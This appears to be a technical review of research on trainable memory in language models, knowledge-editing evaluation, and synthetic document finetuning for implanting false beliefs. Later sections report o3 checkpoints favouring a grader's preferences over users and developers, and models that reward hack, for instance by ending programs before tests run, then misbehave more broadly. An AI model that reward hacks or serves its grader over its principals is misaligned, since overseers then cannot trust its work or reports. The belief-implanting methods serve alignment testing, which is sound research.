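To see what the model stores, Bennett and colleagues made 200 documents with just two facts each, from different categories. One document might say that Angola is in Antarctica and that George Washington mostly played the electric guitar. For each document, they instructed the model to learn one fact, chosen at random, and ignore the other.

At each layer, they took the average of the 256 new memory vectors, m, and compared it with the hidden states of the two answers, here "Antarctica" and "electric guitar":

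alignment = m · (h_targeted − h_ignored) / ‖h_targeted − h_ignored‖

The fraction is a vector of length 1 that points from the ignored answer towards the targeted one. The dot product measures how far the average memory vector extends in that direction, so a positive value suggests that the memory holds more of the targeted fact.

A single value is hard to interpret, because the two hidden states can differ in length. If m lies exactly halfway between them, the formula gives

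(‖h_targeted‖² − ‖h_ignored‖²) / (2‖h_targeted − h_ignored‖)

This is positive whenever the targeted answer has the longer vector. But since the target was random, these differences should roughly cancel out over 200 documents, and a model unaffected by the instruction would have an average near zero.

The restricted model's average alignment was near zero at every layer. In the fully trained model, the alignment became positive in the middle layers and grew stronger in later ones. So the two models write different things, and only the fully trained one favours the fact named in the instruction.

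### Swapping layers

Bennett and colleagues then tested which layers the model needs for this. They replaced one layer of the fully trained model with the same layer from the restricted model, but only while the model was storing a document. They measured how much accuracy and selectivity fell, then put the original layer back before testing the next.

Replacing any of layers 5 to 14 had little effect on accuracy but lowered selectivity, so the model still learned the targeted fact but was worse at leaving out the others. This is consistent with these layers processing the instruction, because without it the model would tend to store everything. If the replacement had only disrupted writing to memory, accuracy should have fallen too.

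The alignment with the targeted fact appears after these layers, so Bennett and colleagues suggest that the model works in two stages, in which layers 5 to 14 represent the instruction and layers 15 to 31 use it to determine what to store. In their view, the model ignores a fact mainly because it never stored that fact strongly, rather than because it filters the fact out when answering.

The evidence for the first stage is fairly good because the swaps tested the effect of changing the model. It also fits loosely with Minder and colleagues' finding that the direction controlling whether Llama 3.1 8B relies on a passage is at layer 16, just after this range. The evidence for the second stage is weaker. Replacing a single later layer did not have the same effect on selectivity, perhaps because every layer has its own memory and the others can compensate for a bad one. Replacing several later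 layers at once would be a better test.

It is also unclear how much of an ignored fact remains in memory. The alignment compares the two facts, so it would be positive even if the model stored both, but the targeted one more strongly. Averaging 256 vectors could also hide a few that contain the ignored fact. To check, one could freeze the memory and train a small separate program to recover the ignored answer from it. If the program succeeded on new documents, the fact would still be in the memory, and an instruction to ignore something private would not be a safe way to keep it out.

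The memory may also contain the instruction. An instruction and a list of five facts probably total fewer than 256 tokens, in which case the 256 stored vectors would include hidden states from the instruction. The model could then apply part of the instruction when it answers. Deleting those vectors after the writing stage and asking the questions again would show whether it does.

### How long a stored fact lasts

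Each new document deletes 256 vectors at random from each layer. If the memory has N vectors and each document replaces K of them, the share of an old document's vectors that survives n later documents is, on average,

(1 − K/N)^n

With Bennett and colleagues' figures of 7,098 and 256, this gives:

| Later documents | Share of vectors left | Vectors left out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 229 |
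| 9 | 72% | 184 |
| 19 | 50% | 127 |
| 50 | 16% | 41 |

In practice, the model forgets faster than this. Bennett and colleagues report that retention falls exponentially over about 20 documents, even though about half the vectors should remain. Wang and colleagues found that the original MemoryLLM's accuracy also fell below the curve the formula predicts. They suggest that a partly deleted fact may not be enough for the model to produce the exact answer.

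The training episodes may add to the problem. In an episode of four documents, the first one still has 90% of its vectors at the end, so the model is never trained to read a memory with bigger gaps. Longer episodes would provide that training. Deleting some extra vectors at random during training would be another option, and would take less compute.

A document also takes up 256 vectors per layer, no matter how little the model is supposed to learn from it. In the February experiment on facts, most instructions targeted a single fact. A document with nothing worth learning would still push out older facts, so in a real system it makes sense to filter out such documents before they reach the memory.

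### Keeping the deleted vectors

*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) extends MemoryLLM by moving the vectors it would otherwise delete into a long-term store. The store holds up to 150,000 vectors per layer and drops the oldest only when it is full. For each question, a search program called the *retriever* fetches 2,560 vectors from the store, and the model reads them along with the 10,240 in its ordinary memory.

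The retriever converts the question's hidden states and the stored vectors into much shorter vectors, a twentieth of the original length, and picks those with the highest dot products. To train it, Wang and colleagues stored all but the last part of a text and used that last part as the question. The loss was

−ln(score of vectors from the same text) − ln(1 − score of other vectors)

This rewards high scores for vectors from the same text and low scores for unrelated ones.

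In tests on SQuAD, M+ could still recall a passage after more than 160,000 tokens of other text, or roughly 300 updates, while the original MemoryLLM could not get past 20,000. The store accounted for only part of the improvement, because a version without it reached about 50,000 tokens with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, a larger memory and more training on long texts. With about 81,000 vectors in the store, the retriever found around 30% of the vectors from the relevant passage, compared with 3% for a random choice.

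The store can stay in ordinary computer memory, so it takes up little GPU memory, but searching it slows the answers. Training took four weeks on eight A100 GPUs for the first stage and about another week for the second. M+ uses separate LoRA weights for writing and reading, which would make it a good basis for the cleaner version of the blocked-gradient experiment. But Wang and colleagues tested it on ordinary passages, with no learning instructions.

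The later version of Bennett and colleagues' paper adds a simpler long-term store to the instruction-following model. For each question, the system compares the question's hidden states, averaged over the middle layers, with the memory vectors of each stored document. It then loads the vectors from the best-matching documents into the memory for that answer. This required no further training in their tests, so a developer could add such a store to a finished model. The store might also make a single document easier to withdraw, although vectors from later documents could still carry traces of it.

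### Documents that contradict each other

In a real stream of documents, later documents will sometimes correct earlier ones. One document might say that Honda created the Porsche 911, and four documents later another might say that Nissan did. If the instructions say to learn both, the model should answer "Honda" after the first and "Nissan" after the second.

Bennett and colleagues tried this briefly in the February version and found that the model did poorly, but they give no figures. They think this is probably because MemoryLLM can't track the order of its updates. When the Nissan document arrives, about 86% of the Honda document's vectors are still in the memory. If nothing marks them as older, the model has no basis for choosing between the two answers.

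This explanation is plausible but untested. Wang and colleagues describe MemoryLLM as always adding new vectors at the end of the memory, so the vectors' positions preserve their order, but it's unclear whether the model can use that order. The training data could be the cause instead. No fact appears twice in an episode, so the model has never had to learn that a later document overrides an earlier one. The writing stage also has access to only the latest 256 vectors in each layer and can't find and remove an older statement about the Porsche.

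M+ gives each vector an age and sorts the retrieved ones from oldest to newest before the model reads them. It did better than the models Wang and colleagues compared it with on a test of working out which event came next in a novel. That suggests it can make some use of order, but the test did not involve conflicting facts.

Training on contradictions would be a sensible first experiment because it requires no change to the architecture. Some episodes would give two different false answers for the same fact in separate documents, and the target would be the answer the model was most recently told to learn. Other episodes should tell the model to ignore the second document, so that the target stays the first document's answer and the model can't succeed just by preferring whatever came last. If the model still mixed up the two answers, adding a number or date to each document would help to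 show whether the cause is a lack of information about their order.

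## Testing what was learned, ignored and left alone

Bennett and colleagues score a model on three measures. Accuracy is the share of targeted facts that were changed, selectivity is the share of ignored facts that were left true, and specificity is the share of neighbour facts that were left true.

At step 3 of the worked episode, "Honda" for the Porsche 911 counts towards accuracy, "Edinburgh" for Henry Mackenzie counts towards selectivity, and "Porsche" for the Cayenne counts towards specificity.

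The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of the reciprocals. With the trained memory's accuracy, selectivity and specificity, in that order, it comes to

3 ÷ (1/95.8 + 1/77.4 + 1/81.1) = 3 ÷ 0.0357 = 84.1

An ordinary average would give 84.8, nearly the same as the harmonic mean, because the three values are fairly close. The choice matters more for the original MemoryLLM, whose very low selectivity lowers its harmonic mean to 38.7, compared with an ordinary average of 58.7.

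Some made-up extreme cases show why no single measure is enough:

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Selectivity | Specificity | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns everything in the document | 100 | 0 | 100 | 67 | 0 |
| Learns nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 0 |
| Gives the new answer for every similar subject | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Picks at random between the true and false answers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

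The first three models each get two perfect scores despite being useless for this task. The random model has a higher harmonic mean than the original MemoryLLM, because MemoryLLM so often stores facts it was told to ignore that its selectivity is far below chance.

Real editing methods can come close to these extremes. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested GRACE, which keeps new facts in a module added to the model. After 1,000 edits in a row, the model kept all its unrelated answers but gave only about 2% of the new ones. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for EMMET, which edits the weights directly. With 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, EMMET changed 94% of the targeted facts, more than any other method tested, but the model's score on MMLU fell from 67% to 15%.

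The three measures don't cover general abilities, so a tester should check those separately. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) recommends LAMBADA and HellaSwag, two tests of completing ordinary text, as controls. The measures also miss false answers memorised in training, and finding those requires the separate check with an empty memory.

The selectivity test covers only whether the model can learn a fact from one category while ignoring facts from other categories, because no two facts in a document share a category. It doesn't show whether the model could learn who made the Porsche 911 while ignoring a false statement about the Ferrari F40.

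### The test episodes

The main test has 216 episodes of ten documents each, while training episodes in the February version had four documents each. Every fact or refusal instruction in the test concerns one of the four held-out categories, such as continents or religions, and none of the test facts appeared in training. A good score therefore can't come from memorising the facts or practising the same instruction.

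After each document, the model answers questions about that document and all the earlier ones in the episode. An episode of ten documents therefore includes 55 tests, each on one document at one point in the episode. The tests measure how well the model learns facts and how long it retains them.

In the February version of the test, each held-out instruction appears in only one wording, so the results do not show how much the model's behaviour depends on phrasing. The documents also come from three reshufflings of roughly the same 4,000 facts. Most facts therefore appear about three times, so error bars that treat every question as independent would be somewhat too narrow.

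### Comparison with context, retrieval and written notes

Bennett and colleagues compared the trained memory with two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3. The context version holds all documents and instructions given so far in its context window. The retrieval version stores them in a database, from which a search program fetches up to four that resemble the question. Both had the same kind of training as the memory model. The scores are for questions about the latest document, in the experiment that mixes fact, format and refusal instructions.

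| System | Accuracy | Selectivity | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM, untrained on instructions | 81.8 | 19.2 | 75.2 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuned context | 79.1 | 51.5 | 80.1 | 67.3 |
| Fine-tuned retrieval | 74.5 | 61.8 | 77.1 | 70.5 |
| Trained memory | 95.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 84.1 |

Specificity hardly differs between the systems, so the trained memory's lead comes from accuracy and selectivity. Retrieval has better selectivity than context but lower accuracy, perhaps because the model can't learn from a document that the search misses or be misled by it.

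Fine-tuning raised the context version's selectivity to 51.5%. Without it, the best of the five prompts that Bennett and colleagues tried, all written by GPT-5.1, reached 22%. In a simpler experiment with only fact instructions, the prompt with the highest accuracy, 88%, also had the lowest selectivity, 13%. The researchers chose prompts by their scores on the test data, which gives the context and retrieval versions a slight advantage.

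Larger models still needed training. Without it, their selectivity was close to zero. Qwen3-14B's was below 3%, so its overall score could not exceed 8.5 even with perfect scores on the other two measures.

The strongest alternative was to have a language model write down what the instruction says to remember, then use these notes in place of the original document. Written notes scored 74.5 overall, and their selectivity was 84.7%, higher than the trained memory's 77.4%. This makes sense, since a fact missing from the notes can't affect the answers.

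Notes scored lower on accuracy. If their specificity was about 75% to 81%, like the other systems', their overall score and selectivity imply an accuracy of only about 62% to 66%. The note-writing model may have left out facts it should have included, or the answering model may have relied on its own knowledge instead of the notes.

Written notes may be the better choice for someone who mainly needs to keep certain information out, such as private details in a transcript. A person can also read the notes and delete a line. However, notes give lower accuracy and take up more of the context window as documents accumulate.

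The same experiment tested refusals. The trained memory refused 98% of the questions it should have, but 11% of its refusals were mistakes. Fine-tuned context refused 87% of those questions, and 7% of its refusals were mistakes. All three systems used the training formats perfectly. The memory also adopted XML, a format absent from training, 67% of the time, compared with 4% for fine-tuned context and 0% for retrieval.

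### Learning one category and refusing another

Bennett and colleagues also tested instructions that combine two requests. For example, an instruction might tell the model to learn the facts about countries, answer "Sorry" to questions about sport, and ignore everything else. The model's training had included instructions to learn a category and instructions to refuse one, but none that combined the two.

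Selectivity fell to 51.1%, about what a model would get by choosing at random between the two answers. The February version of this test used only categories familiar from training and gave the model only one document. Both should have made the task easier than the main test, so the combination itself was probably the problem.

The training data may explain this problem. Every refusal instruction in training also included an instruction to learn the rest of the document. The model may have learned to treat any request for refusals as a sign that it should learn all the other facts, which is the opposite of what the combined instruction requires. Adding some combined instructions to the training data would test this explanation and might also fix the problem.

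Even so, the February version reports about twice the selectivity of fine-tuned retrieval and more than ten times that of fine-tuned context, with similar results on the other measures. It covers 48 combinations of categories, a third of those Bennett and colleagues count.

### Streams of hundreds of documents

Ten documents is a short test for a system that is supposed to keep learning. The later version of the paper includes streams of over 400 documents.

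The fixed-size memory can't hold the early facts through a long stream of documents. Random replacement leaves a document with about seven of its 256 vectors in each layer after 100 later documents, and practically none after 400. A long stream can still show whether the model keeps learning new documents properly after hundreds of updates, but to remember the first ones, the model needs something extra, such as the long-term store that Bennett and colleagues added.

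Methods that edit the weights also work poorly over long sequences of edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, fine-tuning a single layer left the models with about 40% of the new answers, while the other methods averaged 9%. They also tested one of those other methods, MEMIT, on five batches of 20 facts. Each new batch damaged the earlier edits, and later batches were less successful even when first applied.

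Selectivity and specificity can mislead in tests of retention, because forgetting improves them. If the model wrongly stored the false statement that Henry Mackenzie came from Honolulu, that error fades along with everything else in the memory, and the model goes back to answering "Edinburgh". An old document could therefore have excellent selectivity because the model has forgotten all of it. Accuracy is the measure to plot against a document's age, while selectivity is most informative right after the document arrives.

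### The preference test

The preference test uses simulated users and multiple-choice questions. Its main measure of failure is the *leak*, or how often a preference that the model should have ignored still affects its choices. The leak was 6.1% for the trained memory and 10.5% for its competitor.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the preference, because storing any conversation can disturb a model slightly and change a close choice between two dishes. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked whether the changed answers matched the ignored preference more often than chance would explain. The answers did not, so general disturbance probably accounts for most of the leak.

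The model may also choose the matching reply without having learned the user's preference. For example, it might suggest tacos for a birthday because many people like them. If this happens on 30% of questions, a model that had learned none of the preferences would appear to follow 30% of those it was supposed to learn and leak 30% of the rest.

Bennett and colleagues drop such questions, which in the example would cut both misleading figures from 30% to zero. The remaining questions are about less predictable preferences, so they are better evidence of memory but less typical of what users ask.

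Dropping questions also changes the level expected by chance. Suppose the model's original answer is the matching reply on a quarter of the questions. Across all questions, a random change to one of the other three answers then gives the matching reply with probability 3/4 × 1/3, or 1/4. Dropping the questions that already had the matching reply raises that probability to 1/3. Anyone repeating the check needs to calculate the chance level for the questions left in the test.

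The later version also repeats training with six random seeds, which is a clear improvement on the single run in the February version.

The later version also tests implicit instructions, which do not name the category to learn. For example, an instruction could say that the model will be helping a car dealer, and the model would have to work out that facts about car companies matter. In another test, a language model writes the learning instructions. Both tests are closer to real use, since few people would list every category they want a system to ignore. They are also harder to score, because it is less clear which facts the model should ignore. A car dealer, for instance, might reasonably want to know which countries the cars come from.

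### What first-token scoring can miss

Bennett and colleagues score facts by the probabilities for the first token of the model's reply, not by whether the model writes the right answer. They compare the probability of the true answer's first token with that of the false answer's. A targeted fact counts as learned if the false answer's first token is more likely.

This comparison ignores every other answer. After the document about the Porsche 911, a model might assign these made-up probabilities:

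| First token of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 0.60 |
| Honda | 0.04 |
| Porsche | 0.03 |

The test would count this as a success because "Honda" is more likely than "Porsche", even though the model would tell a user that Volkswagen made the car.

The first token may also not be enough to identify the answer. If the true answer is "South Korea" and the false one is "South Africa", both could start with the same token, and comparing first tokens couldn't tell them apart. Even when the first tokens differ, the model might start correctly and finish with something else.

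For ignored and neighbour facts, the comparison avoids penalising the model for a correct answer in a different form. A strict test that accepts only "Spain" for the Autonomous University of Madrid would mark "Madrid" wrong. Comparing "Spain" with "Sweden" tests only whether the document has pulled the model towards the false answer.

The choice of scoring method can affect a specificity score more than the edit does. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) scored the specificity of an unedited Llama 3 8B in two ways. The two scores were 97.6% and 35.7% on about half the questions, and 81.2% and zero on the other half. Because the model had not been edited, these differences came entirely from the scoring. A specificity of 40% after editing could therefore be a large drop under one method and an improvement on the original model under another. Testers should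 report the original model's score next to the trained model's, using the same method for both.

### How scores fall when models write freely

Other editing methods can score much higher when tests compare probabilities than when they check what the model writes. Park and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEND succeeded on 51.5% of the facts when they compared probabilities, but on less than 2% under this rule. The success rate of Zheng and colleagues' method, which puts worked examples in the prompt, fell from 68.8% to 0.4%. Both methods had done well in earlier tests based on probabilities.

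The rule is harsh, since it would reject "Honda, not Porsche" as an answer about the 911. But the very low scores can't all come from answers like that.

Yang and colleagues found a smaller but still substantial fall when they tested six editing methods on three models, making one edit at a time. On CounterFact, the average success rate was 96.5% under the usual scoring and 55.7% when the models wrote their own answers and a second model judged them. For reworded questions, the average fell from 40.5% to 28.3%.

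To find the causes, they changed one part of the scoring at a time on 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a set they built from ordinary question-answering tests. One part was *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer as it predicts each next one, so a model that gets the first word wrong can still get credit for the second. When the prompt included a task instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score on Llama 3 8B from 93% to 85%.

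The length of the answer mattered more. With only the question in the prompt, ROME scored 95% when the researchers cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, but 48% when the model kept generating until it stopped on its own. Many answers began correctly and then went wrong. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the expected "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Adding a task instruction to the prompt helped the models stop sooner, but ROME still fell from 78% to 56% without the cutoff.

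First-token scoring avoids teacher forcing, because there are no earlier answer tokens to supply. But it cuts the answer off even earlier, after a single token. GRACE and WISE are the closest of the six methods to a neural memory, because both keep new facts in added modules. They had some of the largest falls, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to errors that came after a correct answer.

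The trained memory would probably lose less than these methods if it had to write its answers. Its training rewards a high probability for the exact target, so a third answer such as "Volkswagen" should seldom be the most likely, and its prompt calls for only one word. Its refusals and formats also appear in text that the model writes, and it did well on refusals. In an example from the February version, a document falsely named IBM as the maker of the Windows program Event Viewer, and the instruction covered only religions. When asked who makes the program, the trained memory wrote "Microsoft", while fine-tuned context wrote "IBM". A single example can't show how much the fact scores would drop, but it would be fairly easy to have every system write its answers to the same test questions.

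Free generation does not always lower the main score, and a test that uses it can miss failures if it only repeats the original wording of each question. *KLOD* (2026) tested 500 CounterFact facts after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Four of the five editing methods produced exactly the right answer to the original question over 99% of the time, but they scored only 48% to 62% on reworded questions.

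Text before the question can also change the model's answer. Park and colleagues changed facts such as Michael Jordan's sport, from basketball to soccer, and then put a related sentence before the question. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, succeeded 91% of the time without the added sentence. Its success rate fell to 73% when the sentence mentioned something connected with the true answer, such as the international basketball federation, and to 46% when it contained the true answer itself. A similar test for the Porsche 911 would mention Stuttgart, where Porsche has its headquarters, before asking who made the car.

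Negated questions can reveal a cruder shortcut. A model that has learned to say "Honda" whenever the Porsche 911 comes up will also complete "The Porsche 911 was not created by" with "Honda". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested editing methods this way, counting only exact matches, and concluded that most of their apparent success came from shortcuts. Negated questions have no single right answer, so the test can only identify an answer as wrong if it repeats the new fact.

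Researchers disagree somewhat about how to judge written answers. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* favours exact string matching, which it found rarely rejected a correct answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) warns that exact matching can reject answers that use synonyms or a different format, and that any check of the output text may miss old knowledge that remains inside the model. CounterFact's answers are mostly short names, so exact matching should work fairly well for targeted facts. Ignored and neighbour facts need a list of other acceptable answers, such as "Madrid" for the university, or a second model as judge.

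A sensible test would base the main scores on the model's written answers and keep the probability comparison as a supplement. It would include reworded questions and some questions preceded by related text. The table lists common patterns in the results and their most likely causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| High accuracy, low selectivity | The model stores the whole document, perhaps because training did not reach the writing stage or had too few questions about ignored facts |
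| High selectivity and specificity, low accuracy | The model takes in too little of the document, or too many training targets were true answers |
| High accuracy and selectivity, low specificity | The new answer has spread to similar subjects, and training needs more neighbour questions |
| False answers to training facts with an empty memory | The model has memorised the false answers in its weights |
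| Good results for training categories, poor results for held-out ones | The model has learned particular instructions instead of how to follow new ones |
| Selectivity falls when an instruction combines two requests | Training included only single requests |
| Accuracy falls as more documents arrive | Newer documents have replaced the memory vectors |
| Good probability scores, poor written answers | A third answer is more likely than either of the two compared, or the model goes wrong after the first token |
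| Good results in the original wording, poor results when reworded | The model has tied the new answer to particular words |
| Low selectivity and specificity even before training | The model does not know the true answers, or the scoring rejects other correct ones |

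## Training a model to hold any false fact named in its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to adopt false facts given in its prompt, so that testers would not need the separate training runs of synthetic document finetuning (SDF). On facts it did not see in training, the model comes close to SDF on some tests. However, it abandons false facts more easily than SDF models when a user disagrees, and it has not yet improved an actual alignment test.

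### Synthetic document finetuning

The documents in SDF imitate the ordinary texts from which a model first learns its facts. One of the false facts that Slocum and colleagues used is that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They implanted it in three steps:

1. They wrote a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
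2. A language model listed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each kind, then wrote and revised the documents.
3. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The universe context fills in details that a single false statement leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Without this shared description, the documents would be inconsistent on such details.

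Each document starts with a short marker, which the model does not have to predict. The marker and the web pages both make the model less likely to bring up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations. The loss is otherwise the usual one for predicting text, and nothing in it ties the false fact to an instruction. This training is meant to make the model give the false answer with or without an instruction, which memory training has to prevent.

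### Uses and costs

Researchers use SDF to see how a model behaves when it holds a belief they chose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training two copies of the same model on documents that imply opposite preferences on the part of the *grader*, the system that scores the model's work. If the copies behave differently, the difference must come from what they believe the grader prefers, even if neither mentions it. The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, and found that these versions often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Sutradhar and Roger mention that SDF can also set up a tempting situation in which a misaligned model would reveal itself, or replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

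The amount of training grows with the number of beliefs to test. The two-copy method needs two training runs for every saved version, so comparing five versions takes ten runs. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that a typical run at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses about 9,600 documents with 20.5 million tokens in total.

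Their most common problem was that a model could state the new facts when asked directly but did not use them in the test. To make the facts come up more readily, they left out the marker and sometimes the web pages, and wrote documents closer to the test's subject. The training also lowered scores on general benchmarks and made one of their models, gpt-oss-120b, trail off into random text in 2% to 10% of its responses. It also helps to read the documents before training, because flaws can go unnoticed in a large set. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in theirs.

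### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false facts by how hard they should be to implant:

| Category | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
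| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

The cutoff is the date at which the model's training data ends.

They compared SDF with AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly, and with the most persuasive of 20 system prompts that a language model wrote for each fact. The first tests checked whether the model used the fact in other tasks. For the cake fact, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. Prompting and SDF did well, but AlphaEdit did badly.

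Prompting worked less well than SDF once the researchers challenged the belief. They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave the fact up. The SDF models mostly kept their false facts, except for some of the egregious ones, and often argued back with details from the universe context. Having another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made hardly any difference.

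A model could use a false fact in one situation and reject it in another. The model trained on the false fact that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The last group of tests used *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted facts as true, whether they were implanted by prompting or by SDF. Such a probe therefore can't distinguish a belief that survives an argument from one that doesn't.

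In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues trained the probe specifically to catch implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe caught most of the false facts, but it missed all of those dated after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. The model may still believe the facts that the probe caught, because the probe may have picked up on something about the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did.

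Results like these depend heavily on the test. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* reports that a model given a false fact only in its system prompt scored fairly well on multiple-choice measures of belief and worse on free answers. Its author considers this a fault in the multiple-choice measures, since a model that repeats its prompt has not come to believe the fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that SDF does not make beliefs easier to check. A model trained with it could be playing a role or hold the fact only in some contexts, and researchers have to rule out both, as they would for a model without the extra training.

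### Spread to related beliefs

A tester wants a false fact to affect some related beliefs. A model that really held the gravity fact should revise its other physics too, and Slocum and colleagues found that the fact even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Effects on unrelated beliefs would be damage. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* examines how far such effects spread, though for political opinions that models learned from conversations. The shift was gradually smaller for questions further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate task about gender bias.

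An implanted belief may also fail to affect what the model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by ending a program before any tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. A prompt during training that calls reward hacking acceptable largely prevents this, so Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from SDF. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, then taught it to hack on coding problems.

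The model passed tests of belief similar to Slocum and colleagues', including the adversarial ones. But after learning to hack, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. The prompt, by contrast, kept the scores close to those of models that never hacked.

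In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The original model had no such link. This time, models that learned to hack did give more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, at least with this amount of training.

The experiment used only one base model and one set of coding problems, and "reward hacking is acceptable" is more of a value judgment than a fact. The result is still a warning, since false facts are mostly meant to override something. It matters most to someone who plans to train the model further after implanting the fact, because the usual belief tests would not have predicted it.

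### One model for many facts

Sutradhar and Roger start with the same kind of documents but put each document's fact in front of it. The fact stands in a system prompt, between two marks that label it as a fact. To train the model on Angola, for instance, the system prompt would state that Angola is in Antarctica, and the text after it could be a travel article that takes this for granted. The loss covers only the article:

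loss = −Σ ln p(document token | fact in the tag, earlier document tokens)

The model reads the tag but isn't trained to predict it. In one training example, the tag states that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared. The tag and its markup take up 45 tokens, and the loss covers the 187 tokens of a short, wistful essay about the disappearance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a bank of 10,280 facts covering 31 subjects, divided equally among the four categories. For each fact, one language model wrote a universe context and another wrote about 500 documents in different styles and lengths. Some of these documents state the fact, while others mention it in passing. A final round of editing removed hedges and any reference to the true fact. The main model, built on Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,025 of the facts.

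After training, a tester puts a new fact in the tag and otherwise uses the model as a normal chatbot. For example, a version built on Llama 3.1 8B was given the false fact that Microsoft started in Seattle in 1978. Microsoft actually started in Albuquerque, but when the model was asked about records of an earlier office there, it said the office had been an early place of work and not where the company began.

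### Keeping the belief tied to the tag

With hundreds of documents for each fact, the model can lower its loss by storing the fact in its weights instead of relying on the tag. It would then give the false answer with or without the tag. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on documents only, the model held the false facts at a rate of 0.56 without the tag.

They therefore added other examples:

| In the tag | Text that follows | Purpose |
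|---|---|---|
| A true fact | A document that assumes it | The tag does not come to signal that the text is false |
| No tag | An ordinary request and the original model's answer | The model stays the same when it has no fact |
| Nothing | An ordinary request and the original model's answer | An empty tag changes nothing |
| A fact unrelated to the request | An ordinary request and the original model's answer | The model leaves the fact out where it doesn't belong |

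Without the true facts, the model could learn that tagged statements are false and that it should only pretend to believe them, which the method is meant to avoid.

Chat examples make up only 5.6% of the main training set (29,280 of 526,740). They serve much the same purpose as the questions with true targets in memory training, but less directly, because they are general requests that do not ask about the false facts. Someone repeating the work could add untagged questions, such as where Angola is, with the original model's answers as the targets.

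The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, turned out to matter as well. Sutradhar and Roger tried three values:

| Learning rate | Belief with the false fact in the tag | Belief with no tag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Same as the others within 64 steps | Same as before training |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Same as the others within 64 steps | Higher than before training |
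| 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Same as the others within 64 steps | Higher than before training |

Models trained at the two higher learning rates had started to hold the false facts regardless of the prompt. Measuring only belief with the tag would have given no reason to choose the lowest rate. With a true fact in the tag, none of the three rates made the model assert the false version. A low rate is not enough by itself, since the documents-only model had a leak of 0.56 even at 6 × 10⁻⁵, rising to 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher rates.

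This kind of check should include facts from the training set. A model is unlikely to have stored a false fact it never saw, so testing only new facts would miss any false facts it stored during training.

### Belief in facts the model has never seen

On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger describe the rise as roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in facts adds about the same amount. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, that amount is

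(0.86 − 0.65) / 2 ≈ 0.105

Most of the improvement therefore came from the first 100 facts. At the same pace, the rate would reach 1 at a little over 200,000 facts, so the curve has to flatten before then.

The figure of 0.65 for 100 facts may be slightly too high, because it appears to include some answers that mention the prompt. An appendix to the paper gives a figure of about 0.54 when counting only answers that never mention it.

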